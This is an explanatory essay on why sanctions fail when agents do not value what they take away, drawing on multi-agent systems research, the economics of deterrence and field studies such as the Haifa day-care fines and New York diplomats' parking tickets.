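# Sanctions that agents do not care about: why norms built on wrong assumptions about preferences fail, and how the error is found and corrected

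## How a norm with a sanction is meant to change behaviour

A penalty deters only those who mind it. Anyone who attaches a penalty to a rule must therefore guess what the people or programs under the rule would dislike losing, with little information to go on if strangers can join the system. Two fields have worked on this problem. In computer science, designers use rules and penalties to coordinate software agents, and the economics of law enforcement provides a formula for when a penalty deters.

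### Norms, sanctions and the aims behind them

A multi-agent system is a collection of autonomous decision-makers, called agents, that act in a shared environment. The agents may be programs, people or both. The system is open when agents built by different parties can join and leave it, so its designer does not know their preferences.

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, use a two-lane ring road as their running example. The autonomous cars on it have different preferences for speed and following distance. The city council wants the cars to complete a loop quickly, with few of them standing still. These are the council's system-level objectives, which are outcomes the designer wants from the whole system, as distinct from obedience to any particular rule.

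To get there, the council issues norms. A norm is a rule stating what agents should or should not do, and a sanction is a consequence that the designer attaches to violating the norm, to make violation unattractive. Dell'Anna and colleagues write the two as a pair (p, s), where every agent should satisfy p, and any agent that does not incurs s. On the ring road, one pair is a speed limit of 50 km/h with a fine of €100, and another is a minimum gap of 2 metres to the car ahead with a fine of €20. In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) also count rewards for compliance as sanctions, but deterrence concerns penalties for violation.

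A sanction need not be monetary, and someone has to apply it. Yan and colleagues built a small programming language for norms and illustrate it with two agents, alice and bob. Alice has three seconds to reach a goal. If it fails and no emergency excuses it, the program creates a fine. Bob then has two seconds to collect the fine, and if bob fails, the sanction is removal from the system. Even in this toy case, an enforcer has to notice the act, judge it against the norm, choose a sanction and carry it out. Mistakes are possible at each step, and they affect deterrence, as the formula below shows.

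### Why designers punish violations instead of blocking them

The alternative to sanctioning a violation is regimentation, which means making the violation impossible. A council that wants cars off a certain road can close the road (regimentation) or fine drivers who use it (a sanction). Regimentation has the large advantage of working on every agent regardless of what the agent values, whereas a fine stops only the drivers who care more about the fine than about the trip.

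Designers nevertheless often prefer sanctions, and the reason they give most often is that sanctions preserve agents' autonomy. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) explains that regimentation blocks some of the paths a system can take, while a sanction leaves them all open but attaches a penalty to some. An agent with a strong enough reason can still take one of those paths and accept the penalty.

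This argument has force because some violations help. In an example from the same paper, a norm keeps cars below 15 km/h on a road 10 km long, with a fine of €10,000, while the designer's objective is that no car should spend more than 35 minutes on that road. A car that obeys needs at least 40 minutes, so perfect obedience would defeat the objective, and a designer who had regimented the limit would have guaranteed that outcome. With a sanction, the designer can leave the wording of the norm alone and cut the fine to €5, so that more cars speed, as the designer wants. One can object that the designer should have written a better norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues reply that designers often cannot feasibly anticipate every state that the agents and their surroundings can reach and write a suitable norm for each.

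Yan and colleagues associate regimentation with a central authority that controls everything, which they consider impractical in large, highly distributed systems. There, they would have agents supervise one another. *Engineering Social Order* (2000) similarly criticises computer science generally in its abstract, saying that the field relies on rigid rules, constraining infrastructure and security devices when it also needs a more social kind of control. Regimentation also has a technical limit, since a platform can block an upload fairly easily, but forcing one is much harder if the file is on someone else's machine.

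Sanctions are not always the better tool. If a single violation would be disastrous and the designer can block it, preserving agents' autonomy is a poor reason to leave it possible. A designer who chooses a sanction gives up certainty, because each agent then decides whether to comply based on its own preferences.

### The compliance condition

Economists had a theory of that decision well before anyone built software agents. Jeremy Bentham analysed deterrence in 1789. According to *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), economists then largely neglected the subject until Becker revived it in *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

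Becker's premise is that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders need no special psychology on this view. Their benefits and costs differ from other people's, and that is enough. In the notation of the 1974 reprint of Becker's essay, the expected utility of an offence is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

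where p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence (psychic as well as monetary), U is the offender's utility function and f is the monetary equivalent of the punishment. For somebody indifferent to risk, U is a straight line, and the expression comes down to Y − p × f, the gain minus the expected penalty.

Becker's formula has no term for punishing the innocent. Enforcers do sometimes make that mistake, and Polinsky and Shavell include it: a person violates when the gain, net of the expected fine for violating, is better than the expected fine for *not* violating. With that addition, and in symbols suited to agents in general, an agent complies when

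(q − e) × v(s) > g

The symbols mean the following.

- g is the agent's gain from violating the norm, compared with complying.
- q is the detection probability, or more exactly the probability that a violation brings the sanction down on the violator.
- e is the wrongful-sanction probability: the chance that an agent which complied receives the sanction anyway.
- s is the sanction itself, for example a fine of €100 or the loss of some privilege.
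- v(s) is the agent's valuation of the sanction, meaning how much this agent loses, by its own preferences, when the enforcer applies s to it.

An agent that violates the norm can expect g − q × v(s). An agent that complies gains nothing extra and can expect −e × v(s). Complying is better when −e × v(s) > g − q × v(s), which rearranges to (q − e) × v(s) > g.

The two probabilities affect deterrence only through their difference, q − e. If an enforcer sanctions compliant agents as often as violators, the difference is zero and no sanction deters, however painful, because obeying does not lower the chance of being sanctioned. Missing one more violator in a hundred therefore weakens deterrence exactly as much as punishing one more compliant agent in a hundred. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) identify this equivalence as the standard result in the economics of enforcement, and note that it is hard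 to reconcile with the common moral view that punishing the innocent is worse than letting the guilty go free.

Whether e belongs in the formula is open to argument. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, reports the traditional view that it does, because wrongful conviction lowers the pay-off of being innocent. This reasoning holds when an enforcer mistakes an agent's compliance for a violation, since only compliant agents run that risk and it makes complying less attractive. It fails when the enforcer punishes the wrong agent for somebody else's violation. That can happen to an agent whether or not it has committed violations of its own, so the risk cancels out of the comparison and leaves q × v(s) > g. The condition with e therefore understates deterrence in cases of mistaken identity.

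The term v(s) needs the most care because the condition compares it with g, so both have to be in the same units. Only fines have a monetary equivalent that can be read off directly. Becker recognised this difficulty with prison, where the cost to the prisoner is the earnings forgone plus the value the prisoner places on lost freedom and consumption. Both vary from person to person, so the same one-year sentence generally costs more to somebody who could have earned more outside.

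Models of software agents usually avoid this problem by assuming that sanctions and preferences can be measured on the same scale. In the ring-road model, each agent has a budget for each norm, which is the most it would pay to break it, and budgets and sanctions are both whole numbers. An agent with a budget of 2 for speeding obeys a speed limit that carries a sanction of 3. If its budget covers the sanction, it may speed. Monitoring in that model is perfect, so q is 1 and e is 0, and the compliance condition reduces to a comparison of the sanction with the budget. The model also has cautious cars that prefer to drive slowly anyway. For them g is negative, and they comply without any sanction, so a designer can't tell from their obedience whether the fine works.

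Yan and colleagues describe a framework by Fagundes and colleagues in which self-interested agents calculate the expected utility of following a norm and of violating it. The agents consider how likely a violation is to be detected and how much they would lose if it were.

The condition makes the simplifying assumption that agents are neutral to risk. Under it, a 50% chance of losing 10 is the same threat as a 5% chance of losing 100, but many agents would not see them as equal. Becker showed that, for people who dislike risk, a given percentage increase in the punishment deters more than the same percentage increase in the probability of conviction. For people who like risk, the reverse is true. Judges and others with experience of the courts commonly report that certainty of punishment matters more than severity, which in this framework implies that offenders like risk, at least over the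 range of punishments they face. A designer setting sanctions for software agents may have no such experience to go on.

### A file-sharing example

In an invented example, a hundred agents built by different parties share files on a platform. Each agent sometimes receives a request to upload a file that another agent needs. An agent that refuses gains 4 units of value, say in saved bandwidth, but the other agents lose 10 in total, so each refusal causes a net loss of 6. Each agent is still better off refusing, whatever the others do. If all of them refuse once and the harm spreads evenly, every agent gains 4, loses 10, and ends up 6 worse off than if all had uploaded.

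The platform's designer wants files to circulate, and so issues a norm that agents should upload files when asked. The platform cannot force an upload because the files are on the agents' own machines, so the designer has to rely on a sanction. Each agent has a public reputation score and loses points when the platform catches it refusing.

Detection is imperfect, with q = 0.5 and e = 0.05. A platform would produce these figures if, for example, it inspected half of all requests, recognised every refusal it inspected, and misread one in ten of the completed uploads it inspected as a refusal. These errors are about what an agent did rather than which agent did it, so e belongs in the condition, and q − e is 0.45.

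A sanction is large enough to make agents comply if they value the loss at more than 4 / 0.45, or about 8.9. Polinsky and Shavell propose a different target, the harm divided by the probability of detection. This makes the expected fine equal to the harm, so people violate only when they gain more than others lose. Adjusted for wrongful sanctions, this target is 10 / 0.45, or about 22. The higher figure would matter if gains varied. An agent that stood to gain 7 from a refusal should be stopped, because others would lose 10, but stopping it would take a heavier sanction than 8.9. In this example every agent gains 4, so the lower target is enough.

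The designer could also inspect less often. In Becker's theory, an enforcer facing risk-neutral offenders can catch fewer of them and punish each one more, keeping the expected penalty constant. Suppose the platform inspects a quarter of requests instead of half and doubles the sanction to 20. Wrongful sanctions halve along with the inspections, so q − e falls to 0.225 and deterrence is unchanged. But if the wrongful sanctions came from another source, such as false complaints by rival agents, e would stay at 0.05 and q − e would fall to 0.20. Refusing would then add 0.20 × 20 = 4 to an agent's expected sanction, which is no more than the gain from refusing, so agents would have no reason to prefer uploading.

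The designer keeps the inspections at half and sets the sanction at 10 reputation points, assuming that a point is worth 1 to each agent. Then v(s) is 10. An agent that refuses can expect 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −1, and an agent that uploads can expect −0.05 × 10 = −0.5. The condition is met because 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, which is more than 4. The margin is small, but all 100 agents face the same numbers, so they should all comply if a reputation point is worth 1 to them, an assumption that could be wrong.

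## Why a sanction fails when agents do not value what it takes away

The designer of the file-sharing platform had to choose the 10-point penalty before any of the hundred agents joined. Centeno, Billhardt and Ossowski (2010), in *Inducing Desirable Behaviour through an Incentives Infrastructure*, argue that designers of open systems usually have to choose penalties this early, and that doing so undermines the normal way of enforcing norms.

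They point out that a norm only tells an agent what it may and may not do, so the penalty has to matter to the agents that are actually present. A designer who fixes penalties in advance therefore assumes that the agents care about some particular thing, such as money, and that losing a given amount of it is enough to deter them. Traffic fines usually depend on both assumptions, since every driver pays the same sum for the same offence. The designer of a closed system could check these assumptions against the agents, or build agents that satisfy them. Neither is possible in an open system, where an assumption that holds for the current agents may not hold for later ones.

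A sanction is mis-specified when agents value it differently than the designer assumed and therefore do not behave as the designer intended.

The model that Centeno and colleagues use makes the problem easy to locate. They describe the state of the world by a list of attributes, such as an agent's money or its position, and an agent's utility is a weighted sum over the list. One agent might put a weight of 0.1 on the first attribute, 0.2 on the second and 0.7 on the third. A sanction worsens one attribute, so in the notation of the compliance condition

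v(s) = w × d

where w is the weight the agent puts on that attribute and d is how much worse the sanction makes it. The designer chooses d, but each agent brings its own w.

They also ran a small simulation in which thirty agents start in the middle of a grid. Each agent wants to reach a corner, stand on a favourite colour and keep its money. The system's objective is to keep the agents near the centre, so a norm forbids them to go more than 10 squares away and sets a fine of 50 units of money. Every violation is detected. Some agents still cross the line as soon as they reach it, at step 10. The agents' utility drops as they pay the fines, then recovers as they approach their corners. In a second run, every agent gives money a weight of only 0.1.

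This evidence is thin because Centeno and colleagues plot utilities without counting the violators and never try a larger fine. The fines also go to the system, which values money, so it gets something back from each violation. The simulation does show that perfect detection does not guarantee compliance, as the formula predicts when w is small.

### Sixty agents that hardly mind

Suppose 40 of the 100 agents on the platform value a reputation point at 1, as the designer assumed, and the other 60 value it at 0.1. Perhaps those 60 rarely request files, so a good score is of little use to them.

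Each of the 60 agents values the 10 points it would lose at only 1. Refusing an upload therefore raises its expected loss by 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 but gains it 4, so it refuses. The other 40 still face an extra expected loss of 4.5 and still upload. If requests are spread evenly across the agents, 60% of requests go unmet.

An obvious response is to double the penalty. The table shows the extra expected loss from refusing one request at several penalties, for comparison with the gain of 4.

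| Penalty in points | Loss if a point is worth 1 | Loss if a point is worth 0.1 | Agents that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 60 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.9 | 60 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 2.25 | 60 |
| 90 | 40.5 | 4.05 | 0 |

Doubling the penalty, or even multiplying it by five, does not change the behavior of the 60 agents. They comply only when the penalty exceeds 4 / (0.45 × 0.1), or about 89 points, almost nine times the original. Every increase does hurt the 40 compliant agents, because the platform sometimes sanctions them by mistake.

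### Wrong size, wrong object, wrong spread

In this version of the example, the agents dislike losing points much less than the designer expected, but a large enough penalty still deters them.

If the 60 agents valued a point at 0, the designer would have chosen the wrong thing to take away. Then w would be zero, v(s) would be zero for every penalty, and a loss of 1,000 points would deter no better than a loss of 10. The designer would have to remove something else, perhaps download speed. At first, this error looks the same as setting the penalty too low. A designer who tries 10, 20 and 50 points gets 60 refusals each time, whether the agents value a point at 0.1 or at 0.

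A sanction can even encourage the behavior it is meant to prevent. Centeno and colleagues note that some agents may welcome a change that others dislike. A pupil who would rather be at home may enjoy a suspension from school, and a longer suspension would then give that pupil a stronger reason to misbehave.

Formal work on norms can obscure the possibility that agents don't value what a sanction takes away. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna and colleagues assume that any two sanctions are comparable, as sums of money are. This is reasonable for fines, but a ranking by amount is the designer's ranking, and an agent that doesn't care about points is indifferent between all penalties that deduct them.

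A third error is to set a single sanction for agents that value it differently. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) gives an example in which 60% of the agents would pay up to 2 to violate a norm, 30% would pay up to 3, and 10% would pay nothing. If agents violate whenever their budget covers the sanction, a sanction of 2 leaves as many as 90% with a reason to violate, a sanction of 3 leaves 30%, and a sanction of 4 leaves none.

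So a larger sanction repairs wrong spread, provided the designer sets it for the agents who mind it least. This works in the ring-road model because every agent there obeys once the sanction is large enough. But it also exposes all the other agents to a far heavier penalty than they need. In the file-sharing example, 40 agents who would comply at 10 points face a penalty of 90.

### Agents with little to lose

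The repairs above depend on raising the penalty, which is sometimes impossible because a fine can take no more than a person has. Lawyers call somebody who cannot pay the full amount of a court judgment "judgment proof", and Shavell (1986) analyzed how this affects incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with assets of $30,000 takes no more care to avoid an accident that brings liability of $100,000 than one that brings liability of $30,000, because they would lose $30,000 either way.

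With a limit L on what an agent can lose, the compliance condition becomes

(q − e) × min(v(s), L) > g

and once v(s) has reached L, a larger sanction adds nothing to the left-hand side. Suppose an agent on the platform has only 6 units of value at stake in its account. Its extra expected loss from refusing is at most 0.45 × 6 = 2.7, so it refuses at any penalty.

More inspection can still help. If the platform inspects 80% of requests instead of half, q rises to 0.8 and e to 0.08, so (q − e) × 6 = 0.72 × 6 = 4.32, which is enough. Becker advised the reverse, catching fewer offenders and punishing each one more, but that requires a punishment that can be increased. Even if the platform inspects every request, q − e reaches only 0.9, and an agent with less than about 4.4 to lose still refuses.

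A sanction can work even when the limit is lower than the harm. Shavell compares two rules for accidents. Under strict liability, injurers pay for every accident they cause. Those with very low assets take no care, and care then increases with assets. Under the negligence rule, injurers pay only if they failed to take due care. This rule gives a stronger incentive because due care removes the liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. Some injurers therefore take due care even though they could not pay for the whole harm.

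A norm with a sanction resembles the negligence rule, since an agent that complies is not punished unless the enforcer makes a mistake. On the platform, refusing to upload does harm of 10, but an agent with only 9 to lose still uploads, because refusing would add 0.45 × 9 = 4.05 to its expected loss. The limit on what an agent can lose makes the sanction too weak only for agents with less than about 8.9 to lose.

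Shavell considers several remedies, all with drawbacks. The law can require liability insurance. If insurers can observe how careful their customers are, premiums restore the incentive to take care, but if they can't, insured people may take less care than they would with only their own assets at risk. The law can also require a minimum level of assets. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of about $100,000 because accidents are unlikely. Requiring $2 million in assets would shut out operators who would willingly have paid the expected loss. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), he again warns that both policies may keep out people with low assets.

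Another option is to extend liability to a party that has assets and some control over the injurer, as when employers are liable for harm their employees cause. On the platform, that party might be whoever deployed the agent. Shavell also considers imprisonment, which gets around the limit by changing the object of the sanction from money to something else, but it is expensive.

### Identities that are cheap to replace

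A further weakness of a reputation penalty is that it attaches to an account. If an agent can drop the account and open another, it loses at most the time, effort or money needed to switch.

A designer can be right about how much agents value reputation but wrong to assume that the platform can take it away. Suppose all hundred agents value a point at 1, as the designer thought, but can open a new account with a fresh score for 2 units of effort. An agent that loses 10 points will replace its account and lose only 2 instead. Refusing therefore adds only 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 to its expected loss, so all hundred agents refuse, and a penalty of 1,000 points would not change that.

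*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this problem with a repeated game. In each round the system pairs players at random, and each chooses whether to cooperate. Both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gets 2. All players can look up the history of any identifier. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

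When identifiers are permanent, a mild punishment is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round, and as long as no more than half the players leave each round, nobody gains by defecting. If players can change identifiers for free, this punishment fails because a player can defect, take a new name, and meet partners who cooperate with it because they think it is new.

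The remedy is to make a new identity worth less than an old one with a good record. In one version, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", established players sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to accept it. This restores cooperation among established players, but honest newcomers are worse off. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff is about 0.95 instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick also prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does substantially better, at least when fewer than 30% leave each round. A cleverer punishment won't remove the loss, because it comes from how easily players can take new identities.

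An entry fee is less wasteful, since somebody receives the money, but agents again differ in how much they mind losing it. Friedman and Resnick imagine wealthy players who mind a fee only a hundredth as much as poor players do. A fee large enough to stop the wealthy players from defecting and registering again keeps the poor players out altogether.

They prefer a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks who is asking and certifies one identifier per person, using a cryptographic signature that prevents it from learning which identifier belongs to whom. Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at MIT, also blame failures of accountability on disposable online identities rather than on anonymity, and they propose in-person gatherings where each real person gets one virtual identity. With software agents, a designer would presumably have to issue the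 identifier to the operator, who could otherwise start another copy of the program.

### Valuations that change

A sanction can also work at launch and fail later. If all hundred agents valued a point at 1 at launch, but 60 have since been replaced by agents that value it at 0.1, the platform gets the same 60 refusals as in the earlier example. In *Using Incentive Mechanisms for an Adaptive Regulation of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Centeno and Billhardt treat inadequate design and changes in the population as separate reasons for a system to adapt.

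The same agents can also come to care less about what a sanction takes away. A reputation score is valuable because of what it brings later, such as faster service or more willing partners. If the platform stops using scores to decide whose requests come first, points may suddenly lose most of their value. An agent that knows it is about to leave also has no future benefits to lose. Friedman and Resnick exclude this case from their model by assuming that players don't know in advance when they will exit, but real agents often will know.

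A larger penalty can help only if the agent still places some value on points. If a point is now worth 0.5, a penalty of 20 points restores the original deterrent. For a departing agent a point is worth nothing, so the designer would need to take away something else, such as a deposit that the agent forfeits if the platform catches it refusing. Friedman and Resnick mention such bonds, which have the drawback that a central authority must judge the violations.

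### The same violations from other causes

Sixty refusals in every hundred requests do not prove that the sanction is mis-specified, because weak monitoring could produce the same result. Suppose all hundred agents value a point at 1, but 60 of them disguise their refusals as dropped connections, and the platform recognises only six in ten of the disguised refusals that it inspects. For those 60 agents, q falls to 0.3 while e stays at 0.05, so the extra expected loss is only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, and they refuse.

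Here the designer can restore compliance by improving detection, or by doubling the penalty, which raises the expected loss to 5. Neither works on agents that value a point at 0.1. Even if the platform caught every refusal and never made a mistake, they would value the loss of 10 points at only 1.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, observe that other legal scholars use "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms. They propose keeping the first term for injurers who are not caught and the second for injurers who cannot pay. The two problems need different remedies, because a heavier penalty can make up for a low chance of being caught but can't collect money the injurer doesn't have.

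The norm itself may also be a poor one. Suppose the 60 agents have slow connections, so they lose 12 units of value with each upload, while the others lose 10 with each refusal. The agents value reputation as the designer assumed and the monitoring works as planned, but the extra expected loss of 4.5 from refusing is too small to outweigh the 12 they lose by uploading. Raising the penalty to 27 points would make them upload, but each upload would leave the whole group 2 units worse off than a refusal.

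In *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz compare how likely a system is to meet its objectives when a norm is switched off, when agents obey it and when they violate it. If the system does better with the norm off, they suggest disabling or relaxing it. If it does better when agents violate the norm than when they obey it, they suggest relaxing it. They developed the scheme for regimented norms, but the comparison also applies to sanctions, because a designer has reason to want a stronger deterrent only if obeying the norm helps the system.

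Full obedience may be the wrong target. In 2019, Dell'Anna and colleagues ran traffic simulations in which one population consisted mostly of cautious drivers under a speed limit of 3 metres per second. The sanctions that best served the council's objectives left some of these drivers speeding in at least three of the four traffic conditions. On a lightly used road with an obstacle, the best results came with a violation rate of 9% to 17%.

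## What happened when real fines missed what people cared about

In the best-known field study of a small fine, people broke the rule about twice as often after the fine was introduced. This is surprising under the compliance condition, which implies that a penalty agents barely mind should leave their behaviour roughly unchanged.

### Late parents in Haifa

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the child. The parents' contracts gave the closing time but no consequence for missing it.

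For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four carried on as before. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

| Centres | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
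|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

With about 34 children per centre and a five-day week, roughly 5% of pick-ups in the six centres were late before the fine and 10% during it. Lateness rose in all six, mostly over the first few weeks, and stayed high after the fine ended. The further rise in the last column is not statistically significant.

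Poor detection can't explain this, because the centres routinely recorded the names of late parents. But the fine was small. It was 10 shekels, the price of 30 to 40 minutes of baby-sitting, and parents rarely came after 4.30. The fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

But even a small fine should deter slightly more than no fine. If it made parents later, it must have weakened some other reason they had for being on time. Call that other reason m, measured as what a parent loses by being late, and suppose it shrinks to m′ when the fine arrives. With certain detection, a parent is on time before the fine if m > g, and afterwards if

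v(s) + m′ > g

The fine therefore weakens deterrence whenever m − m′ is greater than v(s). In an invented example, an extra half hour is worth 12 shekels to a parent, but the parent would feel 15 shekels' worth of guilt about making the teacher wait, and so comes on time. If a fine of 10 shekels wipes out the guilt, the parent comes late, because the half hour is worth more than the fine. If the centre then drops the fine and the guilt does not return, the parent faces neither and keeps coming late.

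A designer could know exactly how much parents mind losing 10 shekels and still misjudge the fine's effect on them by assuming that the fine would simply add to their other motives.

### Why the other motive might shrink

Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations, and the one they develop most fully is about what parents learned from the fine, not about guilt. Before the fine, parents did not know what a centre would do about repeated lateness, and it might have excluded the child. They learned from the fine that the owner's response was mild.

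"A Fine Is a Price" sketches the Haifa day-care results as a game in which an owner is either severe, and able to exclude a child, or mild, and able only to charge a fine. Parents cannot tell which and consider both equally likely. They keep their lateness just low enough that neither type of owner would bother to act. An owner who charges a fine reveals that she is mild, and since parents value the extra time more than the fine, they become as late as they like. Cancelling the fine does not make her look severe again, so lateness stays up. The model fits the periods before, during and after the fine, but no owner in its equilibrium would introduce the fine, whereas in Haifa the researchers introduced it.

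Their other main account, the one that made the study famous, is that parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not abuse. Once it had a price, they could buy as much of it as they found convenient without feeling guilty. Researchers call it crowding out when a payment or penalty displaces a moral motive for the same behaviour.

This account has trouble explaining the last four weeks. Parents had taken only two or three weeks to double their lateness, so if they had gone back to seeing the free service as a kindness, four weeks should have been long enough for some restraint to return. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They concede that using three norms to explain three facts is not ideal, and that they cannot choose between the accounts from their data.

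They also mention that the fine may have tipped a group from few late parents to many. If one parent is already late, a second adds almost nothing to the teacher's wait, so a group might settle at either level. This explanation involves neither information nor guilt.

Their separate experiment on rewards gives some support for crowding out. They paid students 60 shekels to attend and gave them 50 questions from an IQ test. Students promised an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than students promised nothing extra. The tiny payment apparently changed how the students saw the task, but because it was a reward for effort, the result is only indirect evidence about fines.

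### How well the result has held up

The result rests on six fined centres, and the response was less uniform than those six suggest. Gneezy and Rustichini explain in a footnote that they left out two of the original twelve centres because the recordings were incomplete, but their 1998 draft of *A Fine is a Price* leaves out only one. The draft includes a seventh fined centre, the only one where lateness hardly changed, with late arrivals averaging 6.25 a week before the fine and 6.3 during it. With that centre included, the average for the fined group still rises from 7.75 to 14.9, so the omission did not create the effect.

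The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In remarks that the economics site Econlib quoted in 2005, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. With so few centres, careless counting could affect the results, though neither complaint shows that the counts were wrong.

Partly in response, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres for 18 weeks, this time with the managers' agreement that Rubinstein could telephone them. Six centres introduced the same 10-shekel fine. Lateness in those centres rose again, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. It did not change significantly in the four control centres. The researchers now also had records for each family, which showed that the families who had been late most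 often before the fine increased their lateness most.

That evidence is useful, but it comes from the same two researchers in a short preliminary note. Evidence from other settings is less favourable. When online respondents read a description of the day-care situation, a fine made them less willing to be late, and they returned to their earlier answers when it was removed. But people may misjudge how they would behave with a real teacher waiting.

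In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) gave participants real agreements that they could break. They paid participants in advance for a task. A participant who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants faced no fine for this, some a low fine, and some a fine in proportion to the extra work. The fines went to the partner. Average performance was the same in all three groups.

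Kornhauser and colleagues had measured how much weight each participant gave to other people's interests. Fines reduced performance among the more generous participants and raised it among the more selfish ones, and the two effects cancelled out in the average. If that is right, a regulator who looks only at the overall violation rate could conclude that a fine does nothing when it is changing almost everybody's behaviour. Differences in the mix of generous and selfish people might also explain why populations react so differently to a small fine.

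In a fourth group, the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, which made it harder to see as a fair price for the extra work. This fine increased compliance among the generous participants. That is the most direct evidence that a fine can become a price, because the same kind of payment had the opposite effect when it compensated nobody.

In *Fines versus Damages*, Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020) kept the payment after an accident the same and found that people took less care when they would pay a fine that funded a good cause than when they would pay damages to the victim. So paying the victim is not always the worse choice. In both experiments, the amount of money alone did not determine v(s) for people who cared where it went.

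### Diplomats and their licence plates

Parents in Haifa were certain to pay a fine they didn't much mind. For years, by contrast, police in New York could ticket United Nations diplomats' cars, but diplomatic immunity protected the diplomats from any punishment for not paying. They were in effect judgment proof for parking fines, however much money they had.

Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, analysed the unpaid New York parking tickets of missions from 149 countries between November 1997 and November 2005. By the end of 2002, diplomats had accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. In October 2002, the US State Department allowed the city to remove the official plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets. The city removed plates from vehicles of 30 countries to show that it would enforce the rule.

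Unpaid tickets fell from an average of 978 per country in the five years before the change to 11 in the three years after, a fall of about 98% in the yearly rate. Some diplomats may have started paying their tickets instead of parking legally, so Fisman and Miguel also ran the comparison with paid tickets included. Their estimate implies that paid and unpaid tickets together fell by roughly 97%, or about 94% in the yearly rate because the second period was shorter, so most of the illegal parking did stop.

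The study has no group of diplomats who kept full immunity, so it can only compare tickets before and after enforcement began. Tickets had already dropped once, after the September 2001 attacks, but the second drop was much larger and came just as enforcement began. It is hard to think of another cause big enough to explain it.

It is much less clear which part of the new enforcement worked. Diplomats could keep their plates by paying, so the threat to remove them also made an ordinary fine, usually $55, collectible for the first time. Diplomats may have minded losing $55 once they expected to have to pay it, or they may have complied only to keep their plates. Testing this would require another group whose fines the city could collect, for example from their salaries, without taking action against their cars. The city also gained the power to seek deductions from a country's US aid. It never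 used this power, but some missions may have worried that it would.

So the parking study is strong evidence that an unenforceable sanction fails, but only weak evidence that taking away license plates works better than taking money.

The case also shows how far people comply without any sanction. Under diplomatic immunity, Kuwait's mission averaged 249 unpaid tickets per diplomat per year and Egypt's 141, but Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had none. If only fines mattered, diplomats from all these countries would have parked illegally whenever it was convenient. Fisman and Miguel found that diplomats from countries with more corruption, as measured by existing surveys, left more tickets unpaid. The difference in corruption between Nigeria and Norway corresponds to around an 80% difference in violations. They interpret this as the influence of norms at home, though they can't entirely rule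 out that some diplomats feared embarrassment or punishment there.

Those norms weakened over time. Diplomats committed more violations the longer they had been in New York. The proportional increase was fastest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who started from a very low level. Almost all of this group's increase happened before enforcement began. Fisman and Miguel suggest that diplomats gradually learned they could get away with violations.

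### One amount for rich and poor

Every late parent in Haifa owed the same 10 shekels per child. That was about 0.2% of a month's pay for somebody on the average gross salary of 5,595 shekels a month, and 0.02% for somebody earning ten times as much. If the richer parent also values half an hour at ten times as much money, a fine that outweighs the average earner's gain from being late can be far too small to outweigh the richer parent's.

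One answer is to scale the fine to income, as Finland does for serious speeding offences. Suppose the fine were 5% of monthly income. A driver who earns €2,000 a month would pay €100, and one who earns €20,000 would pay €1,000. In the weighted-sum model, the higher earner puts less weight on each euro, and the larger fine makes up for it.

Scaling fines to income works to the extent that income explains why agents value the fine differently. Two drivers on the same salary can still differ because one has large savings or is in more of a hurry. Neither a flat nor a scaled fine will do much if the driver's employer pays it. A direct test would compare drivers who face different fines for reasons unrelated to how they drive, such as those caught just above and just below a speed at which the fine jumps. The Haifa study has no such comparison and no data on parents' incomes.

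The parking study's results hint that a penalty may not need to scale with income if it takes away something people at all incomes need. Under immunity, diplomats from rich Kuwait and much poorer Chad were among the worst offenders. After the city could take their license plates, Kuwait's rate fell from 249 tickets per diplomat per year to 0.15, and Chad's fell from 126 to zero. This evidence is limited because national income is only a rough guide to what a diplomat earns, and because the $55 fine became collectible at the same time.

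### Which effects software agents could share

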